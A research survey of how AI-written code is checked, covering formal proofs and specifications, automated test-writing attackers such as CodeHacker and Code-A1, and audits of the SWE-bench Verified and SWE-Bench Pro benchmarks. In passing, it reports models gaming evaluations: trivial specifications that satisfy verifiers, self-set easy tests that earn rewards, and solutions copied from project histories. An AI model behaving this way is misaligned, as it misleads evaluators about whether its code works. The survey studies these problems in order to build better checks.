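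The training problems came from a collection of 12,504 specifications that Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. They had inspected a random sample of the translated specifications by hand and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost a requirement in translation, and others were incomplete as people first wrote them.

### Proofs, tests and the translation of intent

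*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that AI could make it practical to rely more on proofs that programs are correct. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years. If AI can write such proofs with little human labor, many more programs could have them, and people might no longer need to read AI-written code. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty would then move to the specification, but regards errors in translating between ordinary and formal language as a manageable risk.

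Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, argue from the limits of testing. Suppose a program fails on a share ε of inputs and a tester draws k inputs independently at random. The chance that the program passes every test is

(1 − ε)ᵏ

If a program fails on one input in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 random tests will all miss the failure. Well-chosen tests are more likely to find it, but they still leave some inputs unchecked, while a proof covers them all.

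Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write Lean programs for two benchmarks. Each model then had up to 50 attempts to prove each test-passing program correct and, if that failed, up to 50 more to prove it wrong. On Verina, Opus 4.6 proved 29 of its 142 test-passing programs correct and GPT-5.1 proved 35 of 136. Neither model proved any test-passing program wrong on either benchmark. The researchers concede that most of the undecided programs are probably correct, so the result mainly measures how well these models could write proofs and does not show how often tests accept wrong programs. They expect stronger provers to narrow the gap between passing tests and being proved correct.

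Amrollahi and colleagues also wrote Lean specifications for six real bugs that the existing tests had missed. One was in a function for generating derangements, rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. The faulty code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself, so it accepted [1,0] as a derangement of [1,0]. The specification exposes this error, but so would a single test on that unsorted list. The specification also requires only that every accepted candidate be a derangement, so a program that accepts nothing satisfies it. They deliberately left it one-sided, to distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code. As a target for a code generator, it would have the same weakness as the Cowbell Packing specification.

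Keles (2025), in *Test, Don't (Just) Verify*, responded to the optimism about proofs by defending testing. When an AI system translates a request into logic, users must trust the translation without proof. A failing test also gives a concrete counterexample, which a failed proof does not. And some properties, such as speed on a particular processor, are easier to measure than to model. The 89 verified programs that exceeded a time or memory limit in the study by Breen and colleagues illustrate this, since their specifications covered neither time nor memory.

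Both Amrollahi and colleagues and Keles favour combining proofs with tests. Amrollahi and colleagues want benchmarks to include both, and Keles suggests proving a simple version of a program correct and then testing the fast version against it on random inputs. They differ mainly in how far they expect a specification to be trustworthy. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that empty specifications are a weakness of proof-based benchmarks, and propose that experts review each specification once, when the benchmark is built. Those experts may find many specifications to correct. Wang and colleagues screened the 762 reference specifications in their Verus study, reviewed the 61 that were flagged, and labelled 36 of those as possibly defective.

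In the first experiment, 249 fewer HumanEval samples passed the larger test suite than the original one, which supports the claim that tests miss errors. This is not evidence that proofs would have caught those errors, because Dafny had accepted nearly all the samples. VCG's failures are more direct evidence for testing, because hidden tests caught 353 programs after Dafny had accepted proofs tied to a specification. But VCG wrote its own specifications, so these failures are weak evidence about proofs against specifications that experts have reviewed.

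In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) check Dafny programs with test inputs contributed by contest programmers as well as with the verifier, because a model can satisfy the verifier with a trivial specification. They also read the postconditions of all verified programs by hand.

A demonstration by Li and colleagues suggests that tests can expose a bad translation before anyone writes a program. They asked their chatbot for a sequence that starts with 0, 0 and 1 and in which each later term is the sum of the previous three, but they deliberately mistyped n−3 as n−4 in the formula. The mistyped definition made no sense for n = 3 because it used a term before the start of the sequence. The chatbot invented a value for that term, and Dafny accepted the new definition. Li and colleagues noticed the problem when they read the chatbot's summary. A test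 in the correct version of their prompt would also have exposed it, because the test requires 4 for n = 5 and the mistyped definition gives 3.

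## Automatic attackers that search for inputs that break code

Hidden tests caught hundreds of programs whose proofs Dafny had accepted, but a fixed set of tests exposes only the errors that its inputs trigger. An automatic attacker reads each program's code and looks for an input that makes that program fail, much as competitors do when they hack each other's programs on Codeforces. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that does this for C++ solutions to contest problems. Before attacking, the agent tests the tools that will be used to judge its attacks.

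### From reading the code to breaking it

In Codeforces problem 1388A, a program must write a given number N as the sum of four different positive numbers, at least three of which are products of two different primes, such as 6, 10 and 14. One submitted program always answered 6, 10, 14 and N − 30 when N was above 30. This answer is wrong when N is 36, 40 or 44, because N − 30 then repeats one of the other numbers. CodeHacker found all three inputs. Random numbers from a wide range would probably miss them, but anyone who reads the code can work them out.

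The agent first examines the program. It can run the program on small inputs to check a suspicion, and use Python to calculate whether a value would overflow or how many steps the worst case would take. It then has three ways to build an input.

*Stress tests* are random inputs, mostly close to the largest permitted size, on which the program's output has to match that of a reference solution. One submission had to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to n so that the product of their factorials was a perfect square. It relied on a pattern that holds for small n, and a stress test made it fail at n = 998,787. *Targeted inputs* are based on an analysis of the code, as in problem 1388A. They may be designed to produce a wrong answer, crash the program or force an algorithm down its slowest path, for example with a long list in descending order. The third method applies only to programs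 that compare strings by hash, a number computed from each string. It searches for two different strings with the same hash, which the program then treats as equal.

A hack succeeds only if the input obeys the problem's rules, the reference solution handles it correctly, and the program under attack fails. The agent supplies only the input, and the expected answer comes from running the reference solution, so the agent can't get that answer wrong.

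### Testing the validator and the checker first

Two programs determine whether a hack meets these conditions. The *validator* tests whether an input obeys the rules, and the *checker* tests whether an output is correct. The checker often has to do more than compare the output with a reference answer, because a problem can have several correct outputs. For N = 36 in problem 1388A, "5, 6, 10, 15" and "1, 6, 14, 15" are both correct.

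In the calibration phase, the agent attacks each tool from both sides:

| Tool | Attack | What a successful attack reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | an input that breaks the rules | The validator is too loose, so correct programs may fail on inputs they never had to handle |
| Validator | an unusual input that obeys the rules | The validator is too strict, so it blocks useful tests |
| Checker | a wrong output that looks right | false acceptance |
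| Checker | a right output that differs from the reference | false rejection |

After a successful attack, the model rewrites the tool with the new case in its instructions. The phase ends when a set number of attacks in a row fail. The model may also wrongly judge an output to be correct, so these attacks use small inputs and a second model reviews the reasoning. Experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly hard problems where the check itself needs a difficult algorithm. They also reviewed every tool the agent changed.

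The starting point was CodeContests+, a collection of contest problems with tests and labelled programs. Some of its tools had clear errors. In problem 309C, memory blocks have size 2ᵇ with b from 0 to 29, but the validator required b to be at least 1, so no test could include a block of size 1. Problem 177C2 allows at most 100,000 pairs of friends among up to 2,000 people, but its validator allowed every possible pair, almost two million, so a correct program designed for the stated limit could run out of time. Older collections had more invalid inputs, and the repaired validators rejected 28.6% of the tests in the original CodeContests and 18.2% of those in TACO.

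For the 1,000 problems that need a custom checker, Shi and colleagues measured the effect of each repair in turn:

| Test suite | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.18% | 95.34% |
| With repaired validators | 82.08% | 95.50% |
| With repaired checkers as well | 84.04% | 96.62% |
| With hacks added | 96.05% | 96.38% |

Removing invalid inputs made the suite look slightly worse, because some wrong programs had failed only on those inputs. Repairing the checkers improved both figures, which adding tests cannot do.

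### What CodeHacker broke

The targets were about 6,000 submissions that passed the tests in CodeContests+ but were labeled wrong in the dataset. The agent broke 64.83% of them with DeepSeek V3.2 as its model, but only 23.76% when that model ran without step-by-step reasoning. The rate was 51.40% with GPT-5-Mini, 35.65% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 23.64% with Qwen3-32B. The choice of model mattered much more than any one part of the agent. Removing a single component lowered the rate with GPT-5-Mini by at most 4.8 points, and the largest drop came from removing the ability to revise failed attempts. Experts inspected 600 randomly chosen hacks and found that all were valid and broke their targets.

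The 96% rejection rate in the table probably overstates how well the new suite works, since the hacks were aimed at wrong programs from the same collection. Scores on newly written programs are a fairer test. DeepSeek V3.2's pass rate fell from 83.3% on the old tests to 81.6% on the new ones, and that of Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 2% of the DeepSeek programs and 7% of the Qwen programs that passed the old tests had an error. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash swapped places, but they were only 0.2 points apart both before and after.

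The hacks were also somewhat useful for training. A small model trained with the extended test suite solved 134 of 287 problems from a different contest site, compared with 126 when trained with the original tests.

### A good input with the wrong answer

CodeHacker can always run a reference solution. An attacker without one must predict the expected answer as well as find a valid input, and a wrong prediction can reverse the result of the test. In the list-maximum task, the input [−3, −5] exposes a program that starts its search from 0, because the program returns 0 instead of −3. If the attacker records 0 as the expected answer, the faulty program passes and a correct one fails.

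Inputs that break programs tend to be unusual, which also makes their correct answers hard to predict. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a model trained to write tests. When the training rewarded finding inputs that break code, 62.56% of the model's inputs broke the faulty program when checked against the correct answer, but only 30.07% of its tests did so with the model's own answer. Other rewards produced more correct answers but fewer inputs that broke the program, and the share of tests that succeeded with the model's own answer stayed at about 30%.

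*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) reports a similar gap for tests that a model wrote to reach untested parts of the code. The tests detected 18.2% of the faults in HumanEval programs and 23.5% in LiveCodeBench programs, but their inputs triggered roughly three times as many.

### Training for correct tests, then for hard ones

A model can learn to satisfy these demands one at a time. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write both programs and tests on problems that each had a reference solution. In the first stage, a test earned a reward if its expected answer matched the reference solution's output and the model had not copied it from the problem statement. In the second stage, the test also had to make a particular wrong program fail. The wrong programs came from the model's own recent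 attempts.

The second reward is needed because the first alone encourages easy tests, but a small model that starts with the second almost never receives it and so has little to learn from. Xu and colleagues moved to the second stage once about 75% of the tests were correct.

The trained model can then use its tests to choose among its own programs. It writes N programs and a total of K tests, and selects the program that passes the most. Let α be the share of tests with a wrong expected answer. Let δ be the share that are correct and expose a given wrong program, taking the program that is hardest to expose. If at least one program is correct, the tests are independent and δ > α, then the chance of selecting a wrong program is at most

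(N − 1) · e^(−K(δ − α)²/2)

The bound guarantees little at the sizes used in the main experiments. With 16 programs and one test for each, it drops below 1 only if δ − α exceeds about 0.58. It does show why more tests may not help, because if wrong answers are as common as successful attacks, extra tests may add only noise.

The table gives the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on TACO problems.

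| Training | Solved with one program | Solved by choosing among 16 with its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.63% | 5.78% |
| Code only | 11.16% | 11.92% |
| Tests only | 7.85% | 15.35% |
| Both | 12.31% | 20.52% |

Training on code alone did little to help the model write useful tests. The second stage of training also made a larger model's tests more useful. When that model already filtered its programs with one published test, its own tests added 0.9 points after the first stage and 3.1 points after both.

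The formula assumes that every input is valid, and the training does not check this. A reference solution may return an output even for an invalid input, and a test that predicts this output would earn the first reward. A validator like CodeHacker's would therefore still be useful.

### Measuring attackers on known faults

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TestCase-Eval, a benchmark with 500 Codeforces problems and 200 wrong submissions for each. In the first task, *fault coverage*, the model sees only the problem and writes N inputs, and its score is the share of wrong programs that at least one of them exposes. In the second, *fault exposure*, the model is given one wrong program and must write a single input that breaks it.

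On the first task, the best model in 2025, Qwen3-32B, covered 95.7% of the wrong programs with 20 inputs, close to the human experts' 97.2%. On the second task it exposed only 43.8%, compared with 93.3% for the experts. The human figures come from just two experienced competitors on 20 problems, but the gap on the second task is large.

Seeing the code helped the experts far more than the models. Without the code, a single input written by the experts exposed 56.2% of wrong programs, and one written by Qwen3-32B exposed 50.8%. With the code, the experts scored 37 points higher and the model scored seven points lower. The task with the code uses a selected sample of the faults, which may be harder, so the model's lower score doesn't mean that the code hurt it.

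In the later CodeHacker study, Qwen3-32B broke only 23.64% of its targets, even though it had tools and could revise its attempts. Those targets had already passed one test suite, which probably made them harder to break. A success rate therefore depends on the particular set of faults as well as the attacker. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.83% of these harder targets, which suggests real progress since TestCase-Eval, and models from late 2026 may well do better.

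### Test writers against code writers

A test writer that trains on a fixed set of faulty programs may stop improving once it can break most of them. ATGen used GPT-4o-mini to write new programs during training from the problem description alone, and kept those that passed the test writer's latest test but failed the full suite. It did not ask GPT-4o-mini to hide errors in the programs, because deliberate errors might not resemble natural ones.

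The trained 7-billion-parameter model wrote a correct test that broke the faulty program in 36.99% of cases, compared with 14.37% before training. Most of the gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning, since a version trained without the evasive programs reached 34.02%.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains the code writer as well. If one model writes both the code and the tests, it can earn easy rewards by setting itself trivial tests. Code-A1 therefore uses two models, rewarding the code writer more when its programs pass and the test writer more when they fail. This makes it safe to let the test writer read the code. One task was to list every distinct set of three numbers in the input that add up to zero. The code writer's program passed the human-written tests but could list the same set twice. The test writer learned to try inputs such as [−2,1,1,1,1], which expose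 the error.

Half of the test writer's reward depends on whether its tests are valid and half on how hard they are. Rewarding only difficulty lowered a combined score for correct answers and detected mutants from 7.14 to 3.94, and rewarding only validity made the tests trivial. Wang, Yan and colleagues also keep a record of tests that the code writer has failed, so that it doesn't reintroduce old errors.

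Across three model sizes, code writers trained this way scored slightly higher, by 0.4 to 1.0 points, than those trained on human-written tests. The method doesn't need human-written tests, but it does need a reference solution for every problem. The test writers remained unreliable, and even the largest gave the right expected answer in only 36.8% of its tests.

### Rewarding specifications for rejecting altered outputs

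*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write Dafny specifications that pass a fixed set of tests. The model receives a finished program without its annotations. Up to half of the reward is for code that Dafny can extract, compile and verify. A specification that passes verification can also earn the other half, in proportion to the share of altered outputs it rejects. A language model chooses these outputs, looking for ones that a weak specification would permit.

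One example is a variant of the list-maximum task in which the program returns −1 for an empty list. The altered outputs are 14, 100 and 3 for [3,1,4,1,5], and 99 for the empty list. A specification that excludes empty lists and requires only that the result be at least as large as every element rejects only the 3, so it earns a quarter of the strength reward. If the specification also requires the result to be in the list whenever the list is non-empty, it rejects three of the four altered outputs.

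This partial credit can lead a model to write a stronger specification than a weak reference. In one program that searches for an item by name, the reference specification required that if the program reported a match, one existed. It did not require the program to report a match whenever one existed, and it rejected only two of eight altered outputs. A rival method gave full marks to any specification at least as strong as the reference, so its specification had already earned full marks when it rejected five. SpecRL's specification rejected all eight.

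On a separate benchmark, SpecRL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average strength from 18.15% to 24.30%, compared with 19.60% for GPT-5.1. Only 10.4% of the trained model's attempts passed verification. An experiment with a smaller model shows why verification has to come first. When training dropped that requirement, strength rose from 22.24% to 29.42%, but fewer specifications verified than before training.

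### What a failed attack shows

If an attacker fails to break a program, the program may be correct or the attacker may be weak. Suppose that a share p of programs are wrong, that the attacker breaks a share s of the wrong ones, and that its attacks never break a correct one. The chance that a program is wrong after it survives an attack is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If 20% of programs are wrong, a program that survives an attacker able to break 65% of the wrong ones still has about an 8% chance of being wrong. If the attacker breaks only 10% of them, as Qwen3-32B did without reasoning in CodeHacker, the chance is about 18%. The share an attacker breaks also depends on the type of fault. In TestCase-Eval, Qwen3-32B exposed 52% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21% of those that exceeded the time limit, so its failure to break a program is much weaker evidence that the program is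 fast enough. All such measurements use faults that an earlier test or person had already found.

Using a second attacker helps only if it catches different faults. Two attackers that each break half of the wrong programs would together miss a quarter of them if their failures were independent, but half if they missed the same ones. Models from the same family may share blind spots, though direct evidence is thin. In the ATGen results, GPT-4o-mini broke 17.2% of the faulty programs, all of which it had written itself, while Qwen2.5-32B broke 21.6% and Qwen3-32B broke 17.9%. The differences are small and the models vary in skill, so these figures neither establish nor rule out a family effect. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write tests and found that its tests helped several stronger models choose among their own programs more than those models' own tests did. Shared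 blind spots could explain this result, but so could the smaller model's training.

There is clearer evidence that faulty code can lead a model to write worse tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs, kept the incorrect ones whose faults were hard to detect, and had each model write tests for its own programs. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them after the code, and 25% when it wrote them before. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not remove the effect. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) likewise found that models shown faulty code wrote more tests that treated the error as correct and fewer that exposed it.

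In Code-A1, by contrast, hiding the code from the test writer lowered the code writer's average score from 56.95% to 55.00%. The results may differ because Code-A1 replaces wrong expected answers with the reference solution's output, whereas the models in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues had to supply their own. Reading the code can help an attacker choose an input, but it doesn't reliably show what the output should be.

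## Stronger tests and audits for software-repair benchmarks

Contest programs are short, and their tasks are stated precisely. Coding agents more often repair a few lines in a large project after reading an informal bug report, and such repairs are harder to test. The best-known benchmark for this work is SWE-bench, released in 2023. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) describes it as 2,294 tasks from 12 widely used Python projects.

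Each task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or request on the code-hosting site GitHub that the project's developers have already resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The patch must then pass two groups of the project's tests, which the agent does not see. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass with the developers' own fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the developers' fix, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else.

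The project's developers wrote the first group of tests to check their own fix, so these tests can wrongly reject other solutions. In one task, a user of the library scikit-learn reports that it ignores an option called "copy". To pass, a patch must issue a warning that the option is deprecated, in the exact words the project's developers chose in a discussion that the agent can't read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this example to explain why 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, three to each task. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of these tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. OpenAI dropped every task in which any of the three reviewers saw a serious problem, and built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the rest.

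The screening included direct questions about unclear descriptions and overly strict tests, but reviewers could report a weak test only as a comment under other problems. The screening therefore probably reduced false rejection much more than false acceptance.

### Adding tests with SWE-ABS

Researchers had already found that extra tests expose errors in code benchmarks. EvalPlus (2023) expanded HumanEval into HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests. UTBoost (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and exposed 345 wrong patches that had passed the original tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) identified one reason wrong patches pass. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks a feature tested in other files.

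Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, combined extra tests with mutants. Their system, which uses GPT-5, works through each task in six steps:

1. The model reads the issue, the original fix and the original tests, then writes more tests.
2. It reviews its own tests for details that only the original fix would satisfy, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
3. A program finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class. The model adds tests for any of these lines that no test has run.
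4. The model writes up to two mutant patches, meant to be wrong but to pass the original tests.
5. Language models vote, three to a mutant, on whether it concerns the issue and whether it behaves like the original fix.
6. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, the model writes a test that rejects it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

One task concerns a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value. The issue asks the program to accept it in any mix of capital and small letters. A mutant that accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No" survived because the original tests tried only the first two. People labelled 100 mutants as equivalent or not, and they agreed with the models' vote on 98.

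The main example comes from Django, a web framework. The task is to make Django pass a database password to PostgreSQL's command-line client through the environment variable PGPASSWORD. Environment variables must be strings, so the original fix converts the password to one. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already a string. Agents on the public leaderboard had submitted 25 patches that passed this test but left out the conversion. SWE-ABS added a test with a number as the password, and all 25 failed it.

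Whether those patches were wrong is debatable. Without the conversion, a numeric password causes an error, but Yu and colleagues summarise the issue as a request only for the new way of passing the password. A strict auditor might say that the new test checks an unstated requirement.

In another Django example, the "save as new" button on an administration page should appear for users with permission to add objects, but Django was checking for permission to change them. One agent's patch required both permissions. The original tests missed the error because none of them covered a user who could add objects but not change them.

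### What the extra tests rejected

Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The table compares the results with those of UTBoost. The middle row leaves out 53 tasks for which SWE-ABS wrote tests that were too strict.

| Added tests | Tasks in which a passing patch now fails | Patches rejected | Average drop in score | Rank correlation |
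|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 105 | 0.70 points | 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS without the 53 tasks | 206 of 500 | 1,683 | 11.22 points | 0.86 |
| SWE-ABS with corrected tests for the 53 | 251 of 500 | 2,184 | 14.56 points | 0.82 |

The full suite rejected 19.78% of the patches. The top agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, saw its score drop from 78.80% to 62.20% and fell from first place to fifth.

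The last column compares the old and new leaderboards, and a value of 1 would mean that the order had not changed. For n agents whose ranks change by d places, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

An appendix to the paper gives 0.79 for the full suite instead of 0.82. Calculating the value from the ranks printed for the 30 agents gives about 0.83, which supports 0.82.

All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores were all between 70.4% and 78.8%, so a small change could reorder them. UTBoost's tests changed the rank of 24 agents while lowering the average score by less than a point. Yu and colleagues also tested 29 models restricted to command-line tools. These models' original scores ranged from 8% to 74.4%, and none moved more than three places. The original tests could therefore distinguish strong models from weak ones, but they were a poor guide to which of two similar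 agents was better.

The first generated tests caused most of the rejections, lowering the average score by 10.34 points on their own. Adding tests for lines of code the first tests did not run brought the drop to 11.30 points, and adding mutants brought it to 14.56. Therefore, neither coverage nor mutants can explain most of SWE-ABS's advantage over UTBoost, which may come from a stronger model or better instructions.

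Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. In 97 of them (64.7%), the new tests rejected a patch that had passed the original tests, compared with 50.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The average score fell by 16.46 points. They conclude that harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. That seems right, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because the 150 tasks came only from those that at least one agent had passed, whereas the 500 in SWE-bench Verified include tasks with no passing patch to reject.

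### Tests tied to the original fix

A test that rejects an accepted patch may be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks (10.6%) had tests tied to details of the original fix. One issue described a crash in the testing tool pytest when it displayed binary data. The original fix used a safe display function and happened to limit its output to 42 characters. SWE-ABS generated a test that required this limit, although nothing in the issue called for it, so a patch that fixed the crash but displayed more characters would have failed.

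The system could catch such tests in steps 2 and 6, but step 6 relied on equivalent mutants, which arose only by accident because the model's instructions forbade them. In Yu and colleagues' example, the mutant differs from the original fix only in a missing comment. It runs exactly the same code, so it can't reveal a test that rejects other correct solutions.

Correct patches can look quite different from the developers' fix. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and audits in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. In one of these, 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' code, and some of the 45 changed a different part of the program.

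Yu and colleagues corrected the tests for the 53 tasks by hand and used the corrected versions in their main results. The average drop of 11.22 points is instead calculated with the original results for those tasks, so it treats every patch that had passed them as correct. It equals 1,683 rejected patches divided by 15,000 (30 agents times 500 tasks).

After correction, the new tests still rejected a passing patch in 45 of the 53 tasks (85%), compared with 206 of the other 447 (46%). The 53 tasks account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections (23%). Some of the corrected tests may still be too strict, or the reviewers may have noticed strict tests more easily in tasks where many patches failed.

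The 10.6% figure is the share of tasks that had a faulty new test, although the paper calls it a false-negative rate. To measure the share of correct patches that the tests rejected, the researchers would need patches already known to be correct.

Two of the researchers also reviewed 100 rejected patches by hand and sorted them by type of error. They found 47 with faulty logic and 35 with incomplete fixes, while the rest had smaller errors, such as a wrong data type. They had no category for correct patches that the tests had wrongly rejected, which means they assumed that all 100 were wrong. The 19.78% is therefore the share of accepted patches that fail the new tests. The share that is actually wrong could be lower if some of the tests are still too strict, or higher if they still miss errors.

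According to Wu and colleagues, the 2025 study of solved issues handled doubtful cases more carefully. It used a tool, PatchDiff, to search for inputs on which a patch and the original fix behaved differently. People then inspected these differences and could label a case as uncertain.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-ABS tested only patches that had passed the original tests, so it could find false acceptance by those tests but not false rejection. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit that started from tasks a model had failed and found mostly false rejection.

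In February 2026, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention, and 5.1% had other flaws.

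One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the original fix introduced but the task description doesn't mention. A patch that gives the function a different name fails before any test runs. In another task, the original fix resolved three issues in a function of the mathematics library SymPy. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

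The 59.4% is not an estimate for SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because tasks whose tests reject correct work are more likely to make a model fail and therefore to be selected. If the other 362 tasks have no such flaws, 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed. o3 solved those 362 consistently, so their tests can't have rejected its usual solutions, though they might reject other correct ones.

The same selection makes weak tests hard to find, because a task whose tests accept incomplete fixes is easier to pass and so less likely to be among the 138. The results of SWE-ABS and OpenAI are therefore compatible. The benchmark can accept an agent's wrong patches on some tasks and reject its correct ones on others, and neither study shows which effect is larger.

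### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. Experts wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task, meant to give enough information without prescribing an implementation. People also checked whether the tests were relevant and whether their results varied from run to run, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*.

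The recommendation lasted until July 2026. By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had audited the benchmark. An automatic filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

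The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. This estimate covers the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%, but it would miss any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

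This audit found more weak tests than the first one. Weak tests were the engineers' most common choice of main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. In the agent-assisted review, they were the main problem for 4.1%. In most of the other broken tasks, the tests were too strict, or the description left out or misstated what the tests required.

### Passing a broken task

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% must include some of them. Let s be the share of tasks that a model passes and b the share that is broken. Even if the model passes every sound task, those make up only 1 − b of the benchmark, so

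share of all tasks passed although broken ≥ s − (1 − b)

With s = 80.3% and b = 30%, the result is at least 10.3%, or about 75 of the 731 tasks. The agent-assisted count of broken tasks gives a minimum of 56 tasks, and the engineers' count gives 105. The true number is higher if the model failed any sound task.

Weak tests can explain some of these passes, because a task with weak tests is broken but not hard to pass. The engineers' figure of 9.4% is about 69 such tasks. Even if the model passed all 69, at least 36 of the 105 passes came from tasks with another main problem. The same calculation for the agent-assisted review gives at least 26 of 56.

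A model can pass one of those tasks without cheating. Its patch may happen to match the one implementation that the test accepts, and the model may guess a function's name from the style of the surrounding code. The reviewers may also have been wrong to call some of the tasks broken.

A model may also have seen the answer before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Because the model relied on its memory of Django, a pass like this does not show whether it could have worked out the fix from the issue.

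Agents with internet access can look up the fix instead of remembering it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from projects' histories.

OpenAI does not report how many of the passes behind the 80.3% came from each of these causes. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks. With those labels, anyone with a model's results could count its passes on broken tasks instead of calculating a minimum. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score for any subset of cleaner tasks.

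### The makers' revision

Scale AI responded in October 2026 with a revised benchmark, made with Reflection AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and discarding 89. The table counts each task once, under the main problem the change addressed.

| Problem | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The grading scripts or test environment decide the result, whatever the solution | 228 | 19 |
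| The tests require something that the instruction does not state | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instruction gives away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark. For 223 of them, the only specific change was to grading files, often to run fewer unrelated tests, so the 66% doesn't mean that OpenAI's 30% estimate was far too low. The problems closest to those in OpenAI's audit are unstated requirements, contradictions and inadequate tests. Together they account for 190 tasks (26%), which is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two teams may not have identified the same tasks.

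Dan and colleagues first used language models to look for problems. One model compared each instruction with the tests and the original fix. Another examined failed attempts by four combinations of model and agent. In one task, the instruction implied that the program should report an application as "Sample.app", and two of the four combinations wrote code that did this. The test required "Sample", because the original fix removed the ".app" ending. The researchers repaired the task by stating in the instruction that the ending should be removed.

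Engineers then reviewed all 200 flagged tasks and rejected the reported problem in 45. For each repaired instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix wrote a solution from the new text. Dan and colleagues kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. SWE-ABS, by contrast, did not require its new tests to accept a solution written independently of the original fix.

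The revision did less about weak tests. The model that looked for them read the tests without running anything, and the engineers wrote no new tests, with one exception. Instead, they discarded tasks whose tests they found inadequate, such as a task whose tests would accept a storage function that never stores anything. They found 34 such tasks among the 731, whereas SWE-ABS had rejected a previously passing patch in 97 of 150 tasks. Some of those rejections may be wrong, because Yu and colleagues describe a manual inspection of the new tests only for SWE-bench Verified. Even so, the gap suggests that weak tests remain in the revised benchmark.

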